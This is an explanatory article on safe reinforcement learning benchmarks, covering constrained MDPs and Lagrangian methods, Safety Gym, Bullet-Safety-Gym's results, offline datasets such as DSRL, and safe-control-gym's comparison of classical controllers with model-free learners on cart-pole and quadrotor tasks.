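# Offline safe reinforcement learning and safe-control benchmarks: DSRL, safe-control-gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym

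## How safe reinforcement learning is tested, and what Safety Gym leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that scored well. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm to stay within a limit. Researchers mostly test it in simulation. In the best-known tests, Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, most tasks require a small robot to get somewhere without hitting things.

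### One robot, two numbers

Point, the simplest robot in Safety Gym, moves on a flat floor, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. The floor has a goal circle with hazards around it, which are circles that the robot can drive through but shouldn't. At each step, the policy, here a neural network, maps an observation from the robot's sensors to an action. The simulator then returns a reward and a cost. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation gives the reward as (D_last − D_now)β, where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal one step ago and now, and β is a constant, with a bonus on arrival. The cost is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 if not. A trajectory is the record of a whole episode, including its states, actions, rewards and costs.

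The quickest route often runs through a hazard, so the two numbers conflict. The standard way to state the conflict is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the cost limit. The expectation averages over the trajectories the policy produces.

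Subtracting a fixed penalty for each hazard gives the agent a single number to maximise, but it may still gain by behaving unsafely. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* gives the example of a car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind the suite, adds that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a one can stop the agent learning anything.

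### Adjusting the fine

The Lagrangian method is that adjustable fine. It subtracts cost times a multiplier λ from the reward, trains the policy on the difference, and after each batch of episodes moves λ according to how far the measured cost J_c was from the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

The settings that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, report for their experiments make a convenient example. They start λ at 0.001, use a learning rate η of 0.035 and set the limit at 25. On the easier constrained version of the Point robot's goal task, a policy that they trained with no regard for cost ran up 48.20 per episode. If the first batch costs that much, λ becomes 0.001 + 0.035 × (48.20 − 25) = 0.813. Before the update, a step that earned a reward of 0.5 inside a hazard was worth 0.499 to the learner. Now it is worth −0.313, so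 the policy starts to steer around hazards. If the cost then drops to 15, the next update lowers λ by 0.35, to 0.463, and some risk becomes worthwhile again. (Ji and colleagues pass the step through Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, so their first move would be nearer 0.035 than 0.812. The direction is the same.)

λ accumulates past violations, so it is still high after the policy has become safe and still low when the policy first becomes unsafe. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as integral control, which is prone to oscillation and overshoot. They added terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change. Evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Ji and colleagues found that a method of this type spent less of its training far above the limit than the ordinary version did,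 whereas *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from an ordinary Lagrangian method on its tasks, even after considerable tuning.

Better cost measurements would not remove the problem entirely. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy with mean cost c and cost limit d, the multiplier's objective is λ(d − c), a straight line in λ. Its minimum is at zero when c is under the limit and at the largest permitted value when c is over it. The paper proposes adding a quadratic term to make the multiplier's response continuous. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows more from control engineering, using a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Researchers are still working on the multiplier update, and a benchmark score for "the Lagrangian method" partly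 reflects how the method was tuned.

### A limit on the total is a weak promise

A CMDP limits only the average total cost per episode. If each violating step costs 1, a limit of 25 in a 250-step episode allows the robot to violate the constraint in 10% of steps on average. Ray and colleagues used the same limit with 1,000-step episodes, which allows violations in 2.5% of steps. Both rates would be too high if each violation were a collision with a pedestrian.

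Averaging costs across episodes can also hide episodes that exceed the limit. *Saute RL* reports the costs several methods incurred while training Safety Gym's Car robot on a goal task. One Lagrangian method averaged 16.65 per episode, well below a limit of 25, but a tenth of its episodes had costs of 51 or more, and the worst hundredth had costs of at least 64.

The alternative is a per-step constraint, which must hold at every moment of an episode. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A single violation breaks the glass, even if the robot behaves safely at every other step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven ways to write a safety constraint. A limit on expected total cost is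 near one end of the range, and a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1 is near the other. They attribute the popularity of the limit on expected total cost to convenience, since costs add up over an episode as rewards do and a Lagrangian method can combine both in one sum.

*FISAR* (2020) shows that a CMDP can express the stricter requirement if each violating step has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0, and the cost limit d is zero. Learning is difficult with this limit because the measured cost can never fall below it, so the update above can raise λ but never lower it. Gu, Yang and colleagues warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a limit of zero may ruin the reward.

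A middle course is to bound the probability that an episode contains any violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives such a bound from a total-cost constraint. For an episode of T + 1 steps and a tolerated probability δ, each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1), each safe state has a cost of −δ/(T+1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting of later steps, this means at most δ violating steps per episode on average, and the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed that average. To guarantee at most a 5% chance of any violation this way, the cost limit must be 0.05. A limit of 25 does not bound that chance at all. The condition is stricter than necessary, because a policy that violates the constraint in only one episode out of a hundred, but for 50 steps, averages 0.5 violating steps per episode and fails the test despite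 its 1% violation probability.

### What the two suites contain

Safety Gym has three robots: Point, the two-wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. Its three main tasks are Goal, where the robot moves to a series of target positions; Button, where it presses whichever of several buttons is lit; and Push, where it pushes a box to a target. Each combination of robot and task has three levels of clutter. The lowest has no safety requirement, which leaves 18 constrained environments. Besides hazards, the clutter includes fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a path. By default, a step with any unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, however many objects are involved and however hard the robot hits them.

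Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 environments and scaled the results so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, scored 1 on each measure. The Lagrangian version of PPO cut the excess over the cost limit to 0.026, but its return (total reward per episode) fell to 0.24. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, had a higher return of 0.784 but an excess cost of 0.593. With the Doggo robot, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned a return of 0.0. A robot can easily meet a cost limit by staying still, so a cost figure means little without the reward.

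Safety-Gymnasium keeps these robots and tasks and adds more, including a racing car, a four-legged Ant, camera-based tasks and tasks in which several agents each control part of one body. The most relevant addition here is velocity-limited locomotion, in which a simulated walker or runner receives reward for moving fast and incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which its speed exceeds a threshold. These tasks have no obstacles, and reward and cost conflict directly. On the HalfCheetah runner, PPO achieved a reward of 7,014 with a cost of 933, while its Lagrangian version achieved a reward of 3,025 with a cost of zero.

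Ji and colleagues' results were less clear-cut in navigation. On the Point goal task from the worked example, PPO earned a reward of 26.32 at a cost of 48.20, well over the limit of 25. A Lagrangian version of TRPO, a close relative of PPO, earned 18.99 and kept its cost to 22.87. The Lagrangian version of PPO earned less, 12.46, and still exceeded the limit with a cost of 37.62. Ji and colleagues link the larger swings in navigation to the randomness of the tasks. They also object to Safety Gym's all-or-nothing cost, because it counts nudging a vase the same as sending it flying.

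### What both suites take for granted

Normal use of both suites involves three assumptions, one of which is that accidents during training are harmless because they happen in simulation. Ray and colleagues trained the Point robot for 10 million steps, so a run that averaged the 2.5% rate throughout training would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. They concede that the usual kind of learner, which has no memory of old experience and no model of its surroundings, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

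Both suites also supply the cost function, so someone has already decided what counts as harm and how to detect it at each step. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that this only moves the hard part of safety into designing the cost function. They reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data could also learn costs, which is reasonable, but the standard tasks don't test it.

The remaining assumption is that the agent starts with no model of the physics. It receives only an observation, a reward, a cost and a signal that the episode has ended. The simulator contains equations of motion, but the learning algorithm has no access to them and must learn the effects of its actions by trial and error. An engineer with a real robot usually has at least approximate equations, perhaps with the wrong mass, and would use them.

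### Learning from a log

If accidents can cause harm, one response is to train the agent without letting it experiment. Everything described so far has been online reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts in an environment and observes the results. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded trajectories and permits no new interaction during training. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) set out a widely used way to test it, in which the dataset comes from an existing controller, called the behaviour policy, and researchers use a simulator only to evaluate the trained policy.

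The central difficulty is distribution shift, the mismatch between the states and actions in the log and those that the learned policy meets or chooses. Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. They train it towards the reward just received plus the highest Q-value in the next state. That maximum ranges over every possible action, including ones that nobody ever took in the log, for which the estimates are guesses. Some guesses are too high, and taking the maximum favours them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, explains that this does less damage online because the agent tries the overrated action, gets less reward than predicted, and lowers its estimate. Offline, nothing corrects the error, and it builds up over successive rounds of training. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement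 Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the usual defences, which are to keep the policy close to the logged behaviour or to make the value estimates deliberately pessimistic.

For costs, by contrast, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. Suppose a competent driver has steered Point around every hazard for a thousand episodes. Every recorded cost is zero, so a network that predicts zero cost everywhere fits the log perfectly. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, might do well on such data. But an algorithm that looks for more reward will find that the straight line to the goal is shorter, and nothing in the log shows that this line crosses a hazard. Real logs are likely to have this gap, because people who run machines try hard to avoid accidents. A reckless driver's log would contain plenty of costs but perhaps no example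 of the detour.

The Lagrangian method is also harder to use offline, because its update needs J_c, the cost of the current policy. An online learner measures J_c by running the policy, but an offline learner has to estimate it from trajectories collected by other policies. If the estimate is too low, λ can fall when it should rise.

Most of the work in the following sections relaxes at least one of these three assumptions. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a set of 16 environments built on the free PyBullet physics engine, keeps all three and serves as the online baseline. *safe-control-gym* (2021) drops the assumption that controllers don't know the physics by giving them symbolic equations of motion for a cart-pole and a quadrotor. Safety filters, which correct an action before the robot carries it out, challenge the assumption that training has to include accidents. DSRL, a collection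 of logged datasets for safe learning, removes trial and error during training. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer the constraint from demonstrations instead of using a supplied cost.

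## Bullet-Safety-Gym: safety judged at the end of training

Bullet-Safety-Gym is an online suite similar to Safety Gym. Sven Gronauer of the Technical University of Munich released his report on it in January 2022. He compares learning algorithms only with one another and includes no baselines from control theory, so the results can't show whether a controller designed from the equations of motion would have done better.

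Gronauer built Bullet-Safety-Gym partly because of software licensing. Safety Gym and many other frameworks ran on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that was then proprietary. Bullet-Safety-Gym used PyBullet, which was free, so anyone could rerun an experiment. This advantage was already disappearing when Gronauer's report came out, because DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced that it would open the source code in 2022. Gronauer also complained that researchers kept testing new algorithms on tasks of their own choosing, which made results hard to compare. He collected tasks from several earlier papers and gave them a common interface.

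### Four robots and four tasks

The simplest robot, Ball, rolls on the ground under a two-dimensional force. Car has four wheels, and its policy sets a target wheel speed and a steering angle. Drone is a quadrotor whose policy sets the speed of each rotor. Ant has four legs with two motors each, so its policy has to learn to walk before it can do anything else. In tasks that require sensing obstacles, the robot also receives 24 simulated laser readings. Each robot can attempt each task, which gives 16 environments.

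| Task | Source of reward | Source of cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Moving fast, clockwise, close to a circle | Leaving the zone between two boundaries | 25 |
| Gather | Reaching green apples | Touching red bombs | 0.2 |
| Reach | Approaching and entering a series of goals | Colliding with solid obstacles or touching ones without a solid body | 10 (25 for Ant) |
| Run | Running along an avenue | Crossing the avenue's sides or exceeding a speed threshold | 25 |

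Episodes last at most 250 steps for Ball, 500 for Car and Drone, and 1,000 for Ant. In Run and Circle, the cost limit is 25 for every agent, so Ant has the same limit as Ball over four times as many steps. If each bomb adds 1 to the cost, the Gather limit allows an average of one bomb every five episodes. Gather is the only task in which both reward and cost are sparse. Most steps bring neither an apple nor a bomb, so the learner gets no information from them about which way to go.

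### Only the final policy counts

Gronauer trains each algorithm for a fixed number of epochs. In each epoch, the algorithm collects a batch of experience and updates its policy. After training, he switches off the random noise used for exploration and measures the final policy's return and cost. He calls this criterion safety at convergence. Violations during training don't affect the score, even in the longest runs, on Ant's version of Reach, which take 96 million steps (1,500 epochs of 64,000 steps).

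The argument for judging safety at the end of training is that many engineers train a policy in simulation, where crashes break nothing, and then transfer it to a real robot. They need the policy to be safe when it first runs on the hardware. That seems right, but the final score comes from the same simulator as the training data, so it doesn't directly test safety on a real robot. The suite rearranges the obstacles at the start of each episode, as Safety Gym does, but never changes the robot.

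Differences between simulated and real robots can cause a policy to violate a constraint. In *SPiDR* (2025), Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues trained policies purely in simulation with domain randomisation, a standard precaution that varies the simulator's physical parameters during training. The policies met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1.

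A bound in the same paper helps to explain the failure:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D]$$

The two C terms are the policy's expected cost on the robot and in simulation. D is the gap between the simulator's predicted next state and the real one, L is how sharply future cost can change with the state, and γ is the discount factor, which weights later steps less. At γ = 0.99, the value Gronauer uses in training, the fraction equals 99L. The bound therefore allows small errors at each step to add up to a large extra cost. A score from simulation alone measures the first term on the right but not the second. To reduce this risk, As and colleagues propose running several simulators with different parameters and adding to the cost wherever they disagree about the next state. Policies trained this way met the limit on both robots.

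Safety at convergence also does little to help a robot that must keep learning after deployment, because any further violations happen on real hardware.

### Five algorithms, sixteen environments

Gronauer tested five on-policy algorithms, which use only data from the current policy for each update. All five also keep each update within a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move at once.

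- TRPO ignores cost. Its return gives a rough ceiling for what a policy can earn when safety doesn't matter.
- TRPO-L is the Lagrangian method applied to TRPO. It carries its multiplier over from one update to the next.
- CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), computes a fresh multiplier at every update and looks for the best step that should satisfy the limit. The calculation is approximate, so a step can still break the limit, though the paper bounds by how much.
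- PDO, or primal-dual optimisation, also carries a multiplier over, and uses it to weigh a reward gradient against a cost gradient.
- PCPO, from *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), first takes a step that improves reward without regard to cost, and then moves to the closest policy that satisfies the constraint.

For each constrained algorithm, Gronauer searched a grid of nine settings per environment and averaged four training runs with different random seeds. He kept the setting with the highest return among those that met the cost limit on average, or the one with the smallest violation if none did. He reports return as a fraction of TRPO's, and normalised cost as the measured cost divided by the limit. An algorithm counts as safe if its normalised cost is 1 or less. Any safe algorithm ranks above any unsafe one, and safe algorithms are ranked by return.

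Five of the environments show the range of outcomes, with return first and normalised cost in parentheses:

| Algorithm | BallCircle | CarGather | CarReach | DroneRun | AntRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.00 (3.19) | 1.00 (4.78) | 1.00 (5.66) | 1.00 (18.4) | 1.00 (38.9) |
| TRPO-L | 0.96 (0.97) | 0.53 (1.35) | 0.02 (0.78) | 0.18 (1.60) | 0.63 (0.61) |
| CPO | 0.72 (0.99) | 0.40 (0.82) | 0.04 (0.88) | 0.35 (0.96) | 0.52 (0.98) |
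| PDO | 0.87 (1.03) | 0.59 (0.98) | 0.04 (0.84) | 0.18 (5.72) | 0.60 (0.48) |
| PCPO | 0.89 (0.93) | 0.51 (0.96) | 0.00 (1.14) | 0.29 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.98) |

TRPO's cost reaches 38.9 times the limit on AntRun and 9.28 times on BallRun, a difference due mostly to episode length. The limit is 25, so the cost is about 973 in an episode of up to 1,000 steps for Ant and 232 in one of up to 250 steps for Ball. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, TRPO is unsafe on more than 90% of steps in all four Run environments and on between a quarter and a third of steps in Circle.

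TRPO-L did best overall. Gronauer counts it ahead of the other constrained methods on 10 of the 16 environments, although on two of those (CarRun and AntReach) another safe method has the same return to two decimal places. However, TRPO-L exceeded the cost limit on three environments (DroneRun, BallGather and CarGather), while PCPO exceeded it on only two, in one case by 1%. Gronauer links TRPO-L's weakness in Gather to the sparse signals there. PDO's costs were 3.6 to 5.7 times the limit on three of the four Run environments. In Run, a policy can exceed the limit within a few updates, and the algorithm then has to reduce costs sharply early in training.

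Constrained methods lose the most return on CarReach, where none keeps more than 4% of TRPO's return and PCPO gets no return while still exceeding the limit. Gronauer normalises by the return of a policy that ignores cost, so these figures don't show how much return the best safe policy would get. The algorithms may have failed, or the task may offer little return once the car has to avoid obstacles. For the same reason, the return of 0.63 on AntRun could be close to the best that a policy can achieve within the speed threshold.

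The pass mark is also a very sharp cutoff to apply to an average of four runs. CPO fails CarRun at 1.02 and PCPO fails DroneRun at 1.01, while many of the passes are between 0.95 and 1.00. Gronauer seems to have chosen the best of nine settings using the same runs he reports, so the scores probably overstate every method's performance somewhat.

### Oscillation and tuning

The severity of the Lagrangian methods' oscillations depended partly on the optimiser Gronauer used for the multiplier. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam increased the oscillations with TRPO-L but reduced the violations with PDO. Ji and colleagues later used Adam for their multipliers in Safety-Gymnasium.

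No single configuration met the limits across all tasks, and every algorithm was sensitive to its settings. This sensitivity is common in deep reinforcement learning, but Gronauer found it worse with constraints, because the methods for enforcing them add more settings. He recommends that anyone proposing a new algorithm compare methods over a grid of settings, since a comparison at one default configuration can mislead.

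CPO shows how much such details matter. Ray and colleagues found that it overshot the limit in Safety Gym. Gronauer got it within the limit on 13 of 16 environments, which he credits to gradually reducing exploration noise to zero during training. The tasks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison. But in the DSRL paper, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) also blame implementation. They write that Safety Gym's version of CPO fell short of its own benchmarks, and that many papers reported suboptimal results because they adopted such code.

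Even with tuning, every algorithm violated constraints at some point during training. Gronauer concludes that on-policy methods of this kind may be unsuitable when a constraint must always hold, such as when a real robot explores.

### What became of the suite

Gronauer has since archived the repository, which has no recorded changes after July 2023, and refers readers to Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym instead. The suite is still in use. Zuxin Liu, the DSRL paper's first author, hosts a fork of Gronauer's code that works with Gymnasium, the successor to the interface Gronauer used. Eight of DSRL's datasets come from the Run and Circle tasks, and according to DSRL's GitHub page, installing DSRL also installs Bullet-Safety-Gym. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) used these datasets in its experiments as recently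 as November 2026.

The environments have changed, so scores on "AntRun" from different papers may not be comparable. *GAS* (2026), another paper on offline safe learning, lists DSRL's episodes as 200 steps long in AntRun, down from 1,000, and 100 in BallRun, down from 250. The changelog for the packaged version of Gronauer's suite also shows that, to stabilise training, the maintainers changed how many simulation steps Drone takes per action in Run.

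Such differences can determine whether a method passes. Liu and colleagues found that many offline methods broke the limit in Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks but could stay within it in Bullet-Safety-Gym's, although the tasks are defined almost identically. They suspect that Bullet-Safety-Gym's shorter episodes make training easier.

Cost limits vary too. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) trained online on the suite with a limit of 25 for every task, including CarReach, where Gronauer's limit was 10. They report that most of the algorithms they compared still struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of oscillations near the limit.

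### What faster simulation changes

Gronauer's protocol requires 576 training runs for each constrained algorithm (nine settings, four seeds and 16 environments), which is a strong incentive to use few seeds. *CRAX*, a benchmark by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (June 2026), reduces computing time by running both the physics and the learning on a graphics processor. On three tasks it shares with Safety-Gymnasium, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times higher, at up to about a million simulation steps per second. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year. They did not time Bullet-Safety-Gym, which, like Safety-Gymnasium, simulates on ordinary processors.

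They used this speed to test how many seeds a comparison needs. They ran each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean score. It was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and shrank only slowly after that. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. Gronauer used different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide to the uncertainty in his four-seed averages, but many of the gaps between methods in his results are well under 20%.

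Tomilin and colleagues also score the part of training that safety at convergence leaves out. Their measure of cumulative violation is

$$\text{CumViol}(\pi) = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}^{\pi}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt$$

where Ĉ(t) is the policy's measured cost per episode after t training steps, d is the cost limit, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. A value of 0.5 means that cost exceeded the limit by half the limit, averaged over training. They computed this for four constrained methods. On a task in which a simulated humanoid must keep below a speed limit, all four were safe at the end, but three had exceeded the limit on the way. One of them, a penalty method called P3O, overshot by more than the whole limit on average. The exception was FOCOPS, a trust-region method, and it barely learned the task. Gronauer's protocol would have recorded four passes.

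The CRAX results on tuning only partly agree with Gronauer's. Safety was less fragile than he had found, since cost stayed near the limit across most settings of three of the methods. Reward was more sensitive to tuning, even to a general PPO setting unrelated to safety, which controls how far an update can move the policy. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, lowering this setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been beating them.

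Like Bullet-Safety-Gym, CRAX supplies a cost function, limits the expected total cost and runs its final test in the training simulator. It doesn't evaluate any method that plans with a model of the physics.

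## safe-control-gym: control theory and reinforcement learning on the same tasks

A control engineer who designs a drone's controller from its equations of motion can often prove before the first flight that the drone will return to its position after a small push. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually don't give the learner those equations, so its policy lacks the guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction that control theory can offer (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*).

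Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning long had few shared tests. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) observed in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that robots in use still relied on control theory, while the literature on safe reinforcement learning had grown from tens of papers to over a thousand in a few years. The same University of Toronto group built *safe-control-gym* so that researchers could run both kinds of method on one task and plot the results on the same axes. Zhaocong Yuan, Adam Hall and colleagues released it in 2021 and revised the accompanying paper in 2022.

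### A cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors

In the cart-pole system, a cart slides along a straight track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller pushes the cart to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. To carry the balanced pole to the right, the cart must first move left so that the pole tips right. Control engineers call such systems non-minimum phase. They are awkward to control because the correct first move increases the position error.

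The 1D quadrotor only moves up and down. If T is its total thrust, m its mass, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity, then z̈ = T/m − g. The 2D quadrotor moves in a vertical plane, with one pair of motors producing thrust T₁ and the other T₂:

$$\ddot{x} = \frac{\sin\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m}, \qquad \ddot{z} = \frac{\cos\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m} - g, \qquad \ddot{\theta} = \frac{(T_2-T_1)\,d}{I_{yy}}$$

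Here x is horizontal position, θ is the tilt, d is the motors' effective lever arm and I_yy is the drone's resistance to rotation. The drone can accelerate sideways only by running one pair of motors harder so that it tilts, which directs part of its thrust sideways and leaves less to hold it up. With a total thrust of mg and a tilt of 20°, it accelerates sideways at 3.4 m/s² and downwards at 0.6 m/s². The usual linear approximation around hover replaces sin θ with θ and cos θ with 1, so it gives nearly the correct sideways acceleration but no downward acceleration.

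All three systems are unstable, so small errors grow unless the controller corrects them. The stabilisation task is to hold the system at an equilibrium, such as hovering at a given point. The tracking task is to follow a target along a circle, a sine wave, a figure-eight or a square. For both, the suite computes a quadratic cost:

$$J^Q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{L}(x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}})^\top Q\,(x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}}) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}(u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}})^\top R\,(u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}})$$

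In this formula, x is the state, u is the input (the forces or thrusts), "ref" marks the target values, and L is the number of control steps in the episode. The matrices Q and R set how much each kind of error matters. J^Q measures how badly the controller does its task. It is a "cost" in the control engineer's sense of a quantity to minimise, and is unrelated to the safety costs of Safety Gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym. The suite uses −J^Q as the reward, so a learner can optimise the same quantity as a classical controller. For cart-pole stabilisation, it also offers the traditional reward of 1 for every step in which the pole stays up.

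### Three additions to the Gym interface

Most reinforcement-learning code interacts with its environment through Gym, an interface from OpenAI. A reset starts an episode, and each step takes an action and returns the result. *safe-control-gym* keeps this interface, so existing learning code runs unchanged, and adds three features.

The main addition is a symbolic model. At every reset, the environment returns the equations of motion, the quadratic cost and the constraints as formulas in CasADi, a library that can differentiate them automatically. Many controllers need those derivatives, for instance to find the linear approximation described above. PyBullet computes the simulated robot's motion separately, so the symbolic equations serve as an engineer's prior model. A researcher can give them the wrong mass or pole length to test how a controller performs with an inaccurate model.

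Constraints take the form

$$c^j(x_i, u_i) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } i$$

For example, the constraint x − 1 ≤ 0 keeps the cart no more than a metre to the right of its starting point. Constraints apply at each step and can limit inputs, such as a motor's maximum thrust, as well as states, whereas Safety Gym constrains only states. A planning controller can use the formula to check a future action. A model-free learner can use the same interface as it would in Safety Gym, receiving a signal after each step that shows whether it broke the constraint.

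Finally, safe-control-gym adds repeatable disturbances. A researcher can randomise the starting state, the masses, the pole length or the quadrotor's moment of inertia, and can add noise, a step or an impulse to the robot's commands or measurements. External forces can simulate wind, or a second agent can choose them to disrupt the robot as much as possible. A configuration file records the settings so that another laboratory can rerun the experiment.

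### The controllers

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) treats the system as linear near its target and finds the feedback rule that minimises the quadratic cost. This rule is u = u_ref − K(x − x_ref), where K is a fixed matrix. K is quick to compute, and running the controller takes one matrix multiplication. However, LQR ignores constraints, and its linear approximation becomes less accurate as the system moves away from the target. Iterative LQR (iLQR) improves the approximation by recomputing it along the path from the previous iteration.

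At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses the model to search for the sequence of inputs that minimizes a cost function over a short horizon without breaking any constraint. It applies only the first input, then repeats the search from the resulting state. The suite has a linear version and a nonlinear one, which predicts better but takes longer to compute.

GP-MPC corrects its prior model by fitting a Gaussian process to the differences between observed motion and the model's predictions. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that gives both an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. For example, if the prior model of the 1D quadrotor has a mass 50% too high, it predicts that the drone will accelerate downward at g/3, or 3.3 m/s², when the thrust is mg. The real drone hovers at that thrust, so the controller learns to add 3.3 m/s² of upward acceleration to its predictions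 there. It also uses the uncertainty to stay further from the constraints where it has little data.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) are the model-free learners, and neither is designed to satisfy constraints. PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the policy. It then discards the batch and collects another. SAC stores its experience and reuses it many times to train a Q-function, and its objective includes a bonus for randomness in the policy to encourage exploration.

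Two further methods, RARL and RAP, train a policy against adversaries that learn to apply harmful disturbances. RARL uses one adversary, while RAP uses a population of them to keep the policy from overfitting to a single one. The suite also has a safety layer for PPO and several safety filters.

### GP-MPC's head start

Yuan and colleagues gave one LQR controller the true physical parameters, and gave a second LQR controller and GP-MPC a prior model with parameters "overestimated by 150%". (Read literally, this means two and a half times the true values, though the label "LQR 150%" suggests one and a half.) All three controllers, as well as PPO and SAC, stabilised the cart-pole and followed a circle of one-metre radius with the 2D quadrotor. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC moved almost exactly as LQR did with the true parameters, so learning had largely corrected for the errors in its prior model.

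The learned policies took different routes to the target, which Yuan and colleagues attribute partly to different objectives and prior information. On the circle, PPO and SAC swayed slowly around the path, possibly because they don't plan ahead explicitly. LQR also had relatively large tracking errors, because its linear model doesn't hold in aggressive manoeuvres.

Yuan and colleagues compared how much data each method needed by plotting error against the seconds of simulated experience used for learning. PPO and SAC needed about 1,000 seconds to match the performance GP-MPC had before receiving any data. GP-MPC reached its best performance with about a tenth of the data PPO and SAC used, or less. After enough training, PPO and SAC both came close to GP-MPC on cart-pole stabilisation, and PPO also matched it on quadrotor tracking, though with much more data. The errors of PPO and SAC fluctuated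 widely early in training.

Data efficiency is valuable mainly when the data has to come from hardware. Collecting 1,000 seconds of data takes about 17 minutes on a real robot. In the project's own speed tests, published in the documentation for *safe-control-gym*, the quadrotor environment ran at 9.28 times real time on a laptop, with 1,000 physics steps per simulated second. At that speed, generating the same amount of data takes under two minutes.

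### Changing the pole and shaking the input

The robustness tests all use cart-pole stabilisation. Yuan and colleagues changed the pole's length in one test and added random noise to the force on the cart in another. LQR and GP-MPC handled the changed pole better than the model-free learners. Yuan and colleagues suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller generalise to similar systems. PPO performed better after training on poles of varying length.

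RAP was strong against input noise and weaker against a changed pole length. Its adversaries had disturbed only the inputs during training, so the policy had not trained with changes to the pole. Anyone who calls a policy "robust" therefore needs to specify the disturbance. The interface makes it easy to test a policy on disturbances it did not train with, which is probably more useful than testing it again on noise it did train with.

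The evidence on how the model-based controllers handle input noise is less clear. Yuan and colleagues write that LQR and GP-MPC were "no less resilient" than PPO or RAP, but they also report that noise degraded GP-MPC's performance. They attribute this to running GP-MPC at a lower control frequency to save computing time, which let noise build up between corrections.

### How much of the lead comes from the prior model

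GP-MPC had its initial 1,000-second lead before it had learned anything, so that lead comes from the equations in its prior model. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference in data efficiency largely to this reasonable prior model.

The prior's errors were also limited to its parameters, which were too high. Its equations had the right form for a cart-pole or a quadrotor, whereas models of real systems often omit effects such as friction or air currents near the ground.

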